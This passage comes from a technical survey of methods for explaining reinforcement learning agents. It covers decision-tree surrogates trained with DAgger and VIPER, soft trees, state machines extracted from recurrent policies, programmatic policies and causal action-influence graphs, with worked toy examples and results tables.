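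Rachum and colleagues propose replacing the return in COUNTERPOL with such a measure, and the target return with a target level $m^*$:

$$\pi_{\text{cf}} = \arg\min_\pi\; |m(\pi) - m^*| + k\,D_{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$$

The result would be the smallest change to the policy that reduces tailgating to a given level. They argue that this is simpler than the original because $m$ depends only on the action probabilities, so it can be calculated without playing any games. The penalty still requires a set of situations in which to compare the policies. COUNTERPOL gets these by playing, but a stored collection could be used instead.

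None of this has been tested as a way to explain an agent. Rachum and colleagues say they don't implement an explanation method. They only describe how to adapt COUNTERPOL and two other methods, one that traces behaviour to training experiences and one that divides the credit for it among input features. Their example explanation, that an agent would crash less if it slowed down when a car was close ahead, is hypothetical.

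Rachum and colleagues built HighJax, a version of a highway simulator that lets users define and measure behaviours, and used it to track one measure through training. For this measure, they picked six situations in which the agent had turned or sped up and crashed within two steps, then averaged the probabilities of those actions. The agent first learned to survive by slowing down and keeping right, then learned to drive faster, with some more collisions. They attribute the last change to the reward for speed outweighing the collision penalties, which they inferred from the returns without using an explanation method.

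They recognise that the choice of situations is a difficulty. A policy may overtake at a distance of 10 metres and score low on a measure that checks only what it does at 20 metres. A policy may also never get into the situations being measured, so its response there could be arbitrary. For example, a slow driver that always keeps right could score high for collisions without ever crashing.

The proposed search could also produce a policy that lowers the collision measure by changing its actions in just those six situations, while still crashing in others like them. If the six are rare, the penalty for changing actions there would be small, so such a narrow change would score better under the formula. An investigator could check for this by testing the new policy in dangerous situations that the search hadn't used, and by counting its crashes in ordinary driving.

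## Decision trees trained to imitate the agent

A decision tree is a policy that a person can follow by hand, unlike the altered policies that COUNTERPOL produces, which are still neural networks that nobody can read. Each internal node holds a yes-or-no question about the situation, such as whether the alien is at most one column away, and the answers lead to a leaf, which gives the action. Trees are the most common kind of surrogate, used in 17 of the 34 works on surrogate policies that Saulières reviews.

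The obvious way to train a decision tree to imitate an agent is behaviour cloning, which means recording the agent's games and training the tree to predict the agent's action in each recorded situation. The tree can predict the recorded actions almost perfectly and still play badly.

### Why copying recorded games fails

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, show how quickly small errors can add up. If a copy picks the wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations that the expert gets into, its expected number of mistakes over $T$ steps can be as high as $T^2\varepsilon$, rather than $T\varepsilon$. This is because one mistake can take the copy into a situation that the expert never got into. The recordings contain nothing about that situation, so the copy may keep making mistakes until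 the game ends. For an error rate of 0.1% over 100 steps, the limit is 10 expected mistakes instead of 0.1.

Ross and colleagues trained simple classifiers to play Super Mario Bros. by copying a planning program that had full access to the game's internal state. The planner always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so its games contained no examples of Mario standing right up against one. The classifiers often ended up in that position and stayed stuck. Recording more of the planner's games didn't help, because the new games lacked those examples too.

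Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Record the expert's games and train a first copy on them.
2. Let the copy play, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Label each of these with the action the expert would take there, and add them to the data.
4. Train a new copy on all the data so far, and go back to step 2.

At the end, the program keeps the copy that did best in validation. The later rounds included many situations where Mario was up against an obstacle, and the copies learned to get past it. In a racing game where a person supplied the steering, the copy stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each, whereas behaviour cloning didn't improve with more laps.

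Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, report a similar difference for trees in Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. A tree trained with this extra data scored 21.0, and one trained only on the network's own games scored −7.6. But they object that the extra data can include situations the network would never get into by itself, and that these affect the structure of the tree. Including such situations is an advantage when the tree is used as a controller, but more debatable when it is used as an explanation, because some of a small tree's few questions may be about situations that don't occur in the agent's own play.

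DAgger also comes with a guarantee. If $J$ is the total cost of a policy over a game and $\pi^*$ is the expert, then after enough rounds one of the copies $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest error that any copy of the chosen type could achieve on the collected situations, and $O(1)$ is a term that doesn't grow with $T$. $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. It is small if the expert can soon recover, but if one wrong action can lose the game, it can be as large as $T$, and the bound is then hardly better than the one for behaviour cloning.

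### Weighting the mistakes that matter

Basic DAgger treats every mismatch between the copy and the expert alike. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, use an imaginary corridor to show how misleading this can be. With some numbers filled in, the agent starts in the middle, with nine squares on either side. A reward of 30 lies just below the second-to-last square on the left, and a reward of 29.5 lies at the right-hand end. The expert walks left and steps down to the reward of 30. A copy that always goes left agrees with the expert on nine of the ten squares it visits, but it walks past the square where it should step down and earns nothing. A copy that always goes right agrees on only one of its ten squares but earns 29.5.

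An agent's Q-values contain the information needed to tell these mistakes apart. If the copy takes action $\pi(s)$ in state $s$, its mistake costs

$$\ell(s,\pi) = V^*(s) - Q^*(s,\pi(s))$$

where $V^*$ and $Q^*$ are the state value and Q-value under the agent's policy. Bastani and colleagues prove that these costs, added up over the copy's games, equal the average difference in total reward between the agent and the copy. Standard programs for building trees only count right and wrong answers, however, so their method, VIPER, gives each state a weight:

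$$\tilde\ell(s) = V^*(s) - \min_{a} Q^*(s,a)$$

Each state's weight is the Q-value that the agent would lose by taking the worst action there. VIPER then runs DAgger, but before training each tree, it resamples the collected data in proportion to these weights, so a state where a mistake is disastrous may appear many times. It trains each tree with CART, a standard algorithm that adds one question at a time, choosing the feature and threshold that best separate the actions. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends the method to several agents.

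VIPER's weight only approximates the loss from a mistake, because it depends on the worst action in a state and not on the one the tree picks. If a state has two good actions and one fatal one, VIPER penalises confusing the two good ones as heavily as choosing the fatal one. Li and colleagues avoid this by penalising each mistake according to the loss it causes.

For agents without Q-values, Bastani and colleagues replace the Q-value with the logarithm of the action's probability, $\log \pi^*(a \mid s)$. The weight then measures how much more probable the network's chosen action is than its least likely one, so it can be large even when the choice hardly affects the reward.

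### The toy agent's trees

The toy agent shoots in three of its 14 states, so a one-leaf tree that always dodges has a fidelity of 11/14, or 79%. Suppose a mistake has a weight of 10 in the three shooting states and 1 in the others. The total weight is then $3 \times 10 + 11 = 41$, and the one-leaf tree has a weighted error of 30/41. The best tree with one split shoots if the alien is at most one column away. It also matches the agent in 11 of the 14 states, but its three mistakes are all in states where the agent dodges a bullet, so its weighted error is only 3/41.

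These weights are invented, and the result depends on them. If shooting has a Q-value equal to the agent's score and dodging has a Q-value of 0, VIPER's formula weights each state by the absolute value of its score, and the weights sum to 25. The last column of the table uses these weights.

| Tree | States matched | Error, weights 10 and 1 | Error, weights from Q-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dodge | 11 of 14 | 30/41 | 4/25 |
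| Shoot if the alien is at most one column away | 11 of 14 | 3/41 | 5/25 |
| Shoot if no bullet is overhead | 10 of 14 | 4/41 | 2/25 |

Now the best tree is the one that tests for the bullet, although it has the lowest fidelity of the three, because shooting with a bullet overhead counts as a much worse mistake than missing a shot. A small tree from VIPER therefore shows which distinctions matter most for the reward, and these may not be the ones that best predict the agent's choices.

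With two questions, one about the alien and one about the bullet, a tree matches all 14 states and the weights no longer matter.

### Pong, and proofs about trees

Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on Pong with a DQN that scored a perfect 21. The DQN received images, but the tree received seven numbers extracted from them, such as the position and speed of the ball and the paddle. They compared the smallest trees that reached a given score with VIPER and with plain DAgger:

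| Score | Nodes, VIPER | Nodes, DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

Both methods need many more nodes to gain the last point. VIPER needs six times as many to score 21 as to score 20, presumably to cover rare situations.

The aim of this work was verification, which is much easier with a tree. For any state, Bastani and colleagues could calculate how far all the features together would have to move before the tree chose another action. Their program finds the nearest point in each leaf that gives a different action, then takes the closest of these points. This took under three seconds per state. For a neural network with the same inputs, a leading verification tool took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four states and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour. The calculated distance is the distance to the nearest counterfactual, so a tree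 supplies exact counterfactuals with little computation. However, these counterfactuals are for the tree, and the agent may switch actions at different points.

Bastani and colleagues also verified a tree for a simplified Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. The network and its 31-node tree both got the maximum score in 50 test games. A program that searches for violations of logical formulas then found a starting position from which the tree loses. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle swings back and forth and may miss it. The network didn't lose from this position, though they point out that it may have other weaknesses that they had no way of finding. They repaired the tree by adding a node at the top, and separately found that a slightly longer paddle also solved the problem. In both cases they could prove that the controller never loses, provided the ball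 starts in the upper half and has a minimum vertical speed.

A decision tree with a single question got a perfect score on a task in which a cart must move to the right while balancing a pole. The proof that the tree keeps the pole up covers only the first ten time steps and relies on a linear approximation of the physics.

### Size, fidelity and reward

A person can trace one decision through a tree of almost any size, but the 769-node Pong tree has 385 leaves, each with its own rule. According to *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), VIPER's trees can always provide the rules behind an action, but people can't do the computation for a deep tree themselves.

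Limiting the size can cost a lot of reward. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) trained trees with a maximum size of 1,024 and compared their average rewards with those of the original networks:

| Task | Tree | Network |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 488 | 500 |
| Mountain Car | −102 | −101 |
| Acrobot | −86 | −84 |
| Lunar Lander | 233 | 149 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,023 | 8,898 |

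In the three simplest tasks, the trees did almost as well as the networks. In HalfCheetah, where a simulated two-legged body has to run, the tree got only 56% of the network's reward. Bastani and colleagues had reached 96% in this task, but their tree had 9,757 nodes and copied a much weaker network, which earned a reward of 4,189.

The Lunar Lander tree scored 84 points more than the network, so it can't be making the same choices. This makes it a better controller but a suspect explanation of the network. Li and colleagues had a similar result in Acrobot, where their network averaged −102 and nearly all their trees did better, including some limited to a single node.

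Reward and fidelity are therefore different measures, and a study that reports only one does not establish the other. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) reports fidelity for two surrogates of an agent that reconfigures a power grid. A tree with 199 nodes matched 78.3% of the agent's choices, while a forest of 100 trees with 190,628 nodes matched only 63.3%. A larger surrogate can evidently be less faithful as well as harder to read. If agreement among the top three actions counts as a match, the single tree's fidelity rises to 99.9%, so most of its mistakes were near misses.

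Even so, 78.3% is close to the fidelity of the toy tree that never shoots. A fidelity figure needs to be compared with a baseline, the share of states in which the agent takes its most common action.

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, trained decision trees to imitate networks that steer groups of drones and exchange messages, reaching 97.9% fidelity. The trees have about 1,800 internal nodes per drone at a depth of 15, so they are useful mainly for automated analysis. A verification program used them to estimate a 0.3% probability of collision, below the 1% limit. When Farooq and Iqbal ran the original networks in simulation, the safety figures differed from these estimates by less than 0.6 percentage points.

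This is a better check than fidelity alone because it compares whole flights, but it still doesn't guarantee that the result holds for the networks. For seven drones, the paper gives a worst-case error of 1.68 percentage points for part of the calculation and says the total is well below the limit, but 1.68 points already exceeds the limit.

### Soft trees, linear leaves and trees of the future

A soft tree replaces each yes-or-no question with a weighted sum of all the features. Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the probability of taking the right-hand branch at node $i$ as

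$$p_i(x) = \sigma\bigl(\beta(x^\top w_i + b_i)\bigr)$$

where $x$ is the list of features, $w_i$ and $b_i$ are a learned list of weights and a learned constant, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. A large $\beta$ makes the branches nearly all-or-nothing. Each leaf holds a probability for every action. Because the formula changes smoothly with the weights, the tree can learn by gradient descent, like a neural network.

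A single soft node can reproduce the toy agent perfectly with the weighted sum $2 - |d| - 3b$, but this is the agent's own formula, so the surrogate is no easier to read. An ordinary tree uses simpler tests but needs more of them. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley, Dahlin and colleagues copied a network with 1,419 parameters. Their best soft tree had 190 parameters and came close to the network's reward, while ordinary trees needed 330 to 570 parameters to match or slightly beat the network. Soft trees deeper than five levels matched the network's choices less well, apparently because they overfitted, whereas ordinary trees matched them better as depth increased.

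Soft trees can also be unstable in training, because a change near the top alters which situations reach the nodes below. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) avoids this by growing the tree gradually, adding nodes only where they help. In tests with 3 to 31 nodes, the asymmetric trees, given enough nodes, came closer to the original agent's reward than full trees of the same size.

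Linear model U-trees imitate the agent's Q-values instead of its actions. They divide the situations with questions, as an ordinary decision tree does, but each leaf contains a linear formula. The tree for the toy agent needs only one question, whether $d$ is negative. If it is, the Q-value of shooting is $2 + d - 3b$, and otherwise it is $2 - d - 3b$. Unlike a tree of actions, such a tree also shows how close the agent is to switching actions.

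A small error in a Q-value can change which action ranks highest. In Wang and colleagues' Seaquest example, the gap between the best two actions was so small that a tree could get within 1% of the Q-values and still pick the wrong action most of the time. Li and colleagues copied Q-values with ordinary trees, which have constants in their leaves. In Acrobot, these trees got the worst possible reward, −500, at every size up to 63 nodes. Mern, Krishnan and colleagues (2022) report in *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* that linear model U-trees and soft trees also lost a lot of performance in earlier tests, although linear leaves should do better than constant ones.

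Some methods build the tree to earn reward. Li and colleagues choose the questions that minimise

$$\sum_{s} \Bigl( -A(s,\mathbb{T}(s)) + \alpha\,\mathbb{1}[\mathbb{T}(s) \neq \pi^*(s)] \Bigr)$$

where $\mathbb{T}(s)$ is the tree's action, $A$ is its advantage under the network's policy, and $\alpha$ sets how much a mismatch matters in itself. In CartPole with seven nodes, this raised the average reward from 168 for behaviour cloning to 194. With 63 nodes, behaviour cloning was slightly ahead, at 191 against 187. They chose $\alpha$ by the rewards it produced, which favours their method.

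Other methods don't use a network. Saulières describes one by Silva and colleagues that trains a soft decision tree by reinforcement learning and then converts it into an ordinary one. This tree isn't a surrogate because it doesn't imitate an agent, so the tests at its nodes explain only its own choices.

Mern and colleagues build a different kind of tree, which shows what the agent is likely to do next. Their program simulates the policy many times from the current situation and groups the runs by the action taken at each step. Each node shows an action, the probability that the agent will reach it, and examples of the situations that lead to it. The program merges rare actions into common ones when the loss in Q-value is small. Like RACCER, the method needs a simulator.

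One test used a simulated epidemic in which an agent decides the order in which cities start vaccinating. The agent alone scored −149.8 and the trees −152.2, a loss of 1.6%. LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the current situation, lost 23.0%. This comparison favors the trees because the original network still chose among the actions that the tree allowed. The 1.6% is therefore the loss from restricting the network, not the loss from replacing it with a stand-alone surrogate.

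Such a tree shows what will probably happen, but less about why. Mern and colleagues infer from the average situations in the nodes that the agent favours cities with many uninfected people to give the vaccine time to work. Testing this would require changing the numbers of uninfected people and running the agent again.

### Objects instead of pixels

Nearly all these trees take a short list of meaningful numbers as input rather than pixels. A test on a single pixel, such as whether the one in row 40 and column 31 is brighter than 0.5, means little to a reader, and the results of many such tests can change at once when a ball moves slightly.

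Dahlin and colleagues trained trees directly on 96 by 96 pixel frames of a racing game. The soft trees couldn't complete the task. Ordinary trees of depth 16 matched the network almost perfectly on a single track, and depth 20 was enough for three tracks. But the car always started from the same point, and the data for each track came from at most ten laps. The test frames were a random tenth of the frames from those same laps, so most of them must have had near-duplicates in the training data. The high fidelity is therefore weak evidence of how the trees would respond to a new track.

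A decision tree can still be hard to understand when its inputs are features computed by a network. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2025) compresses Atari frames into 16 numbers before building a tree. The tree for one Ms. Pac-Man agent first tests whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283. A person can follow the tests to an action without learning whether feature 12 relates to the ghosts.

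Most researchers therefore extract objects first. Saulières describes a method that finds the game's sprites, the small pictures of characters and objects, and gives the tree their coordinates. More recent systems use neural networks to find the objects. The choice of features matters even without images. Farooq and Iqbal's trees had a fidelity of 78.2% with the drones' raw observations and 97.9% with 50 features the researchers designed, such as the distance to the nearest target. Similarly, the toy agent's tree needs only two questions because it is given $|d|$. With $d$ itself, it would need separate questions for an alien on the left and on the right.

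The tree and the network then have different inputs, and the tree can't represent a reason that depends on information missing from the features. For example, a colour change to Breakout's bricks ruined the play of Beylier and colleagues' DQN agents, but a tree that receives only the bricks' positions would keep playing as before, provided that the program could still find the bricks. This difference wouldn't show in ordinary games, where the bricks never change colour.

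### The same choices for different reasons

The main objection to surrogates as explanations is that a tree can make the same choices as the agent for different reasons, and then choose differently in unfamiliar situations. The losing position in the simplified Pong is an example, since the tree and the network had equal scores in every test game.

Li and colleagues provide further evidence, though they don't present it as such. In Pong, their tree and VIPER's scored about equally well, but VIPER's tree got into situations that differed much more from the network's (0.34, against 0.09 for their own tree, on a measure where 0 means no difference). In a commercial fighting game, they compared two trees that copied the same network and played roughly as well as it did. To choose attacks, the tree built for reward relied mainly on how far the player had got in a combination of blows, while the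 behaviour-cloned tree relied on distance, energy and which skills were available. Li and colleagues consider the first tree's explanation more reasonable, given the rules of the game, but the network may not be using that strategy.

A tree can use information that the network lacks. Farooq and Iqbal included the time remaining among their trees' features, but they list only positions, velocities and local sensor readings as the drones' observations. If a tree splits on the time remaining, that feature may help predict the network's choices without being a reason for them.

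A surrogate tree's fidelity, or how often it chooses the same action as the agent, can be measured. A tree with low fidelity isn't a good description of the agent. High fidelity is weaker evidence, because it covers only the situations in which it was measured. If two features always change together in recordings of ordinary play, more of these recordings won't help determine whether the tree and the agent rely on the same feature.

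Suppose the toy game has a warning light that comes on whenever a bullet is overhead. The agent's formula doesn't include the light, but the tree's training data do. Since the light and the bullet always appear together, the tree-building program can use either one, and the rule "shoot if the light is off and the alien is at most one column away" has a fidelity of 100%.

An intervention on one feature separates the two. Take the seven states without a bullet, switch the light on, and run both models. The agent's choices don't change, but the tree now dodges in the three states where it used to shoot. The two models still agree in the other four, because both dodge there anyway. Those four states would hide part of the problem in an overall average, so a better score for feature $j$ is

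$$C_j = \frac{\text{states in which both models switch to the same new action}}{\text{states in which at least one model switches}}$$

For the light, $C_j$ is 0 out of 3.

With an Atari agent, an investigator could make the change in Toybox and extract the tree's features from the same frames that the network receives. DAgger's extra data don't replace this test, because the only unfamiliar situations they include are ones the copies reached by playing, and no sequence of moves in this game separates the light from the bullet.

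A tree that passes every such test can still explain a single choice incompletely. For example, two trees reproduce the toy agent exactly, but one checks the alien first and the other checks the bullet first. At $d=3$, $b=1$, the first tree chooses to dodge because the alien is too far away, without checking the bullet, while the second chooses to dodge because of the bullet, without checking the alien. Either fact is enough for the agent to dodge, but each tree's path includes only one of them.

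None of this matters if the tree replaces the agent, as Bastani and colleagues intend. The network is then used only to train the tree, and the questions along the path are the actual reasons for the action, whatever the network would have done. Someone deciding whether to use the tree needs to know how well it plays, what can be proved about it and whether it is small enough to check. In CartPole, the choice is easy because a tree with a handful of nodes plays perfectly. In HalfCheetah, using a tree means either giving up nearly half the reward or accepting thousands of nodes. If the network stays in use, a proof about the tree doesn't apply to the network.

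## State machines, programs, causal models and text as surrogates

A decision tree chooses an action from its current inputs, so a tree that receives only the latest frame can't imitate an agent that remembers earlier ones. A tree also doesn't show what an action is meant to achieve. Researchers have tried other surrogates to address these limitations, and some of them build on decision trees.

### Turning a network's memory into a state machine

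A recurrent network carries a memory, a list of numbers that it updates at every step. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, describe such an agent as

$$a_t = \pi(h_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(f_t, h_t)$$

where $h_t$ is the memory and $f_t$ is a list of features that the network extracts from the frame. Both contain continuous numbers, so nobody can list the possible memories and work out what each one does. Koul and colleagues therefore turn the network into a Moore machine. This has a finite number of states, each with a fixed action, and every observation moves the machine from one state to another.

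Suppose the toy game shows each bullet for one step only, but the bullet takes two steps to land. An agent that copes with this needs a third state, in which it dodges and remembers that a bullet is still falling. The table gives the next state for each observation:

| Current state | No bullet, alien near | No bullet, alien far | Bullet visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot | Shoot | Dodge | Dodge, bullet falling |
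| Dodge | Shoot | Dodge | Dodge, bullet falling |
| Dodge, bullet falling | Dodge | Dodge | Dodge, bullet falling |

The memory matters only in the last row, where a near alien doesn't lead to a shot.

Koul and colleagues extract a machine from a trained network in five steps:

1. Run the agent and record its features and memory at each step.
2. Train two autoencoders, networks that compress a list of numbers and then restore it, one for the features and one for the memory. Each number in the compressed code is −1, 0 or 1.
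3. Insert both into the agent's network, so that all its features and memory pass through these codes. If it now plays worse, train it to match the original action probabilities.
4. Run it again, treat each distinct code as a state or an observation, and record which state follows each pair.
5. Merge states with a standard minimisation algorithm.

The code needs a special activation function, $\phi(x) = 1.5\tanh(x) + 0.5\tanh(-3x)$. The usual $\tanh$ is steep around 0, which makes it hard for the network to settle on the middle value, whereas $\phi$ has a slope of 0 at that point.

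A memory code of 64 numbers has about $3 \times 10^{30}$ possible values, but the agents used at most a few thousand. In 12 tests on artificial tasks with a known machine, the method recovered that machine exactly 11 times. The table shows the best-scoring machine for each Atari game:

| Game | Network's score | States before merging | States after | Observations after | Machine's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
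| Pong | 21 | 373 | 3 | 10 | 21 |
| Freeway | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 21 |
| Bowling | 60 | 26 | 24 | 1 | 60 |
| Boxing | 100 | 1,173 | 13 | 79 | 100 |
| Breakout | 773 | 1,898 | 8 | 30 | 423 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,931 | 6 | 27 | 1,430 |

The state machine is extracted from the agent's own network, so it should be more faithful than a tree trained from scratch. But rounding the network's numbers can change its behaviour. In Breakout, the player has to press the fire button after clearing the first wall. The rounded network never does, and its score falls by nearly half. Koul and colleagues attribute such losses to rare situations that the autoencoders reconstruct poorly.

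They concluded from the machines that the Pong agent needs no memory, because each observation leads to the same action whatever the current state. The Bowling and Freeway agents ignore the screen, since their machines have only one observation. The other three agents seemed to use both memory and observations.

### What the machines left out

In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) revised several of these conclusions. They found the small machines hard to interpret because a single state could cover frames that have nothing in common for a person. Merging states preserves the machine's behaviour but not the meaning of its states. There is probably also a lot of freedom in which states to merge, because Pong's 373 states and 372 observations make about 139,000 pairs, most of which can never have come up in play.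 The algorithm was designed for machines with such gaps, and it can merge two states if the recorded data don't distinguish them.

Danesh and colleagues kept the large state machine and simplified only its diagram, for instance by replacing a fixed sequence of states with one arrow. This left the decision points, the states where the next state depends on the observation. To see what a decision depended on, they took two frames that led to different branches and assigned each pixel a share of the difference in the network's response.

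In Pong, the two frames were almost identical. The ball starts each round in a slightly different place depending on whether the round is odd or even, and the agent used this difference to choose between two sequences of moves. The distinction didn't look useful, so they tested it by functional pruning, in which a program removes one branch at a time, sends the machine down the most common branch instead, and keeps the change if the score doesn't drop by more than a set tolerance.

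| Task | States | Decision points | Decision points after pruning | Score | Score after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 384 | 2 | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| Bowling | 630 | 5 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Boxing | 1,097 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Breakout | 1,659 | 5 | 0 | 404 | 404 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 895 | 34 | 0 | 3,060 | 3,080 |
| Seaquest | 2,244 | 18 | 0 | 2,580 | 2,580 |
| Space Invaders | 1,914 | 35 | 0 | 1,820 | 1,820 |
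| CartPole | 8 | 7 | 2 | 500 | 500 |
| Lunar Lander | 1,389 | 249 | 230 | 204.9 | 197.3 |

All seven Atari state machines could play equally well from a fixed list of moves, without any information from the screen. Agents trained with a stronger algorithm gave the same result, including a Seaquest agent that scored about 381,000.

This is a good reason to be careful with saliency maps. Greydanus and colleagues took their maps of a Space Invaders agent as evidence of a sophisticated aiming strategy. Danesh and colleagues studied different agents, so their results don't refute that claim, but their Space Invaders machine performed no worse when it stopped responding to the screen. In Ms. Pac-Man, the highlighted places seemed to serve only as arbitrary landmarks.

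But pruning shows what an agent needs for its score, which can differ from what it uses. The unpruned Pong agent, for example, did respond to the ball's starting position. The Atari games in these tests were deterministic, so the same moves always produced the same frames. In such a game, either the memory or the screen is enough to tell how far the game has got. That explains how one analysis could find that Pong needs no memory and the other that it needs no observations. The memory and the screen are redundant, like the bullet and the distant alien when the toy agent dodges at $d=3$, $b=1$.

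A machine without decision points, such as the one for Boxing, shows only that no observation changed its usual path during recording. The original network might well react if the opponent did something new. An investigator could run a similar test in Breakout by moving the ball in Toybox and seeing how the network responds. The test has to use the network because the extracted machine has no entry for frames it never received.

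Where the task varies at random, the observations matter more. The pruned CartPole machine sensibly switches from pushing left to pushing right when the pole starts to fall to the right. The Lunar Lander machine kept 230 decision points, too many for a short description. In Atari games with added randomness, different runs gave largely separate sets of states. Danesh and colleagues don't know whether their method fails there or the agents really store many fixed sequences.

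### Programs close to a neural policy

A short program can use past observations and produce a continuous action, such as how far to press the accelerator. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) search for programs that drive a simulated racing car. A person first writes a sketch, a grammar that limits the form a program can take. Their sketch allows if-then conditions that switch between PID controllers, a standard type that corrects for the current error, the sum of recent errors and the latest change in the error.

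Searching for high reward directly is hard because a small edit to a program can change the reward a lot. Verma and colleagues therefore train a neural network to drive and use it as a guide. In each round, the search looks at programs similar to the current one and picks the program $e$ whose outputs are closest to those of the network $e_N$:

$$d(e_N, e) = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \lVert e(h) - e_N(h) \rVert$$

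$\mathcal{H}$ is a set of recorded driving histories. The search adds new histories to it, as DAgger does, and stops when a new program earns no more reward than the previous one.

One of the resulting programs sets the acceleration from the engine speed $r$ and the car's position $p$ across the track, where 0 is the centre line:

$$\text{acceleration} = 3.97\,(r^* - r_t) + 0.01\sum_{i=t-4}^{t}(r^* - r_i) + 48.79\,(r_{t-1} - r_t)$$

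The target speed $r^*$ is 0.44 if $p$ is between −0.001 and 0.001, and 0.40 otherwise. A reader can see at once that the program holds the engine near a target speed and ignores the other 27 sensors. The condition on $p$ is less informative than it looks, because if the track runs from −1 to 1, this range is only a thousandth of its width and the car is probably very rarely inside it.

| | Network | Program |
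|---|---|---|
| Lap time, easier track | 0:54.27 | 1:01.56 |
| Lap time, harder track | 1:49.66 | 2:38.87 |
| Standard deviation of steering, easier track | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Standard deviation of steering, harder track | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Distance before crashing, two sensors blocked half the time, easier track | 21 m | 1,976 m |
| The same, harder track | 71 m | 1,477 m |
| New tracks completed | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

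The program is slower, by 45% on the harder track, but it steers more smoothly and handles new tracks and faulty sensors better. Without the sketch, or without the extra histories, a 12-hour search found no program that could finish a lap. Verma and colleagues also proved that if the engine speed has barely changed over the last few readings, the acceleration can't jump by more than 0.49.

These driving results may be less exact than they look. The 2018 tables give a single figure for each track, but *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a follow-up that used 25 random seeds, reports that the simulator can behave differently even with the same seed.

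Like the Lunar Lander tree that outscored its network, the program is a suspect explanation of its network because it drove better on the new tracks. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) describes the method as imitation learning, but Verma and colleagues stress that they imitate the network only to guide the search and that their goal is high reward. The idea of a target engine speed also came from the sketch, so any program the search found would have contained such targets, whether or not the network computes anything like them.

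The choice of sensors is easier to check. Verma and colleagues blocked engine speed and track position because they knew the programs relied on them, and the network crashed almost immediately. Evidently the network also responds to at least one of these sensors, or missing readings in general disrupt it. Blocking the 27 sensors that the acceleration program ignores would help distinguish these possibilities.

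### A causal model of the game

People who ask why an agent did something often want to know what it was trying to achieve. To answer such questions, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) use an action influence graph in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*. Its nodes are quantities in the game. Each arrow links one quantity to another that it affects, and is labelled with the action that produces the effect.

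Their main example is a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with four actions and nine variables. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists the variables, which include the numbers of workers, supply depots, barracks and soldiers, and the enemy units and buildings destroyed. For the action "train soldiers", arrows run from depots and barracks to the number of soldiers, and an equation fitted to the agent's recorded moves gives the size of the effect.

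To answer "Why did you build a supply depot?", the program follows the arrows from that action to the reward. Depots allow more soldiers, which destroy enemy units and buildings. If the chain is longer, the program keeps only the first and last links.

To answer "Why not build barracks?", the program starts from the current values, which include one supply depot and two barracks, and uses the equations to estimate the values under which building barracks would be the best choice. In the published example, that state has three depots. The program then puts the variables that differ, here one depot instead of three, into a template. The resulting answer is that the agent prefers to build a depot in order to have more depots, because its goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

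A person has to draw the graph by hand, which Madumal and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness. They argue that saying which quantity affects which is much easier than modeling the whole game, and that the arrows can be tested against data. Still, the explanations can't include a quantity or an effect that the person left out.

A bigger problem is that the model leaves out the agent's policy. Suppose one agent builds a depot because it has too few, and another builds one on every tenth move regardless. If both build a depot in the same situation, with the same graph and equations, their actions get the same explanation. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) concedes this. The equations describe the game, so they can explain why an action would be good but not why the agent chose it.

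### Adding a tree to the causal model

The distal method therefore adds a decision tree that imitates the agent. The tree has only as many leaves as there are actions, so its paths are short. Suppose the path to "build a supply depot" tests the numbers of soldiers and barracks. The program keeps only the variables that also lie on the causal chain for that action. Depots lead to soldiers and not to barracks, so the explanation should mention soldiers. (The paper's worked example does so, but its text says that barracks are the shared variable.)

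For "why not" questions, the program shifts the thresholds on the path slightly until the tree picks the other action. If the agent has three barracks and the tree tests for more than two, the program tries 1.99, and the tree chooses to build barracks. No player can have 1.99 barracks, but the answer is easy to interpret as meaning that the tree would build barracks if the agent had two or fewer.

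The last addition is a recurrent network that predicts which later action the current one makes possible. People often mentioned such later actions when they explained an agent's behavior themselves. The method can then explain, for example, that the agent trains soldiers to make an attack possible.

The tree predicts the agent's next action better than the causal equations in all six tasks (accuracy in percent):

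| Task | Best causal equations | Small tree | Unlimited tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 86.0 | 96.8 | 97.1 |
| Mountain Car | 69.7 | 88.7 | 86.8 |
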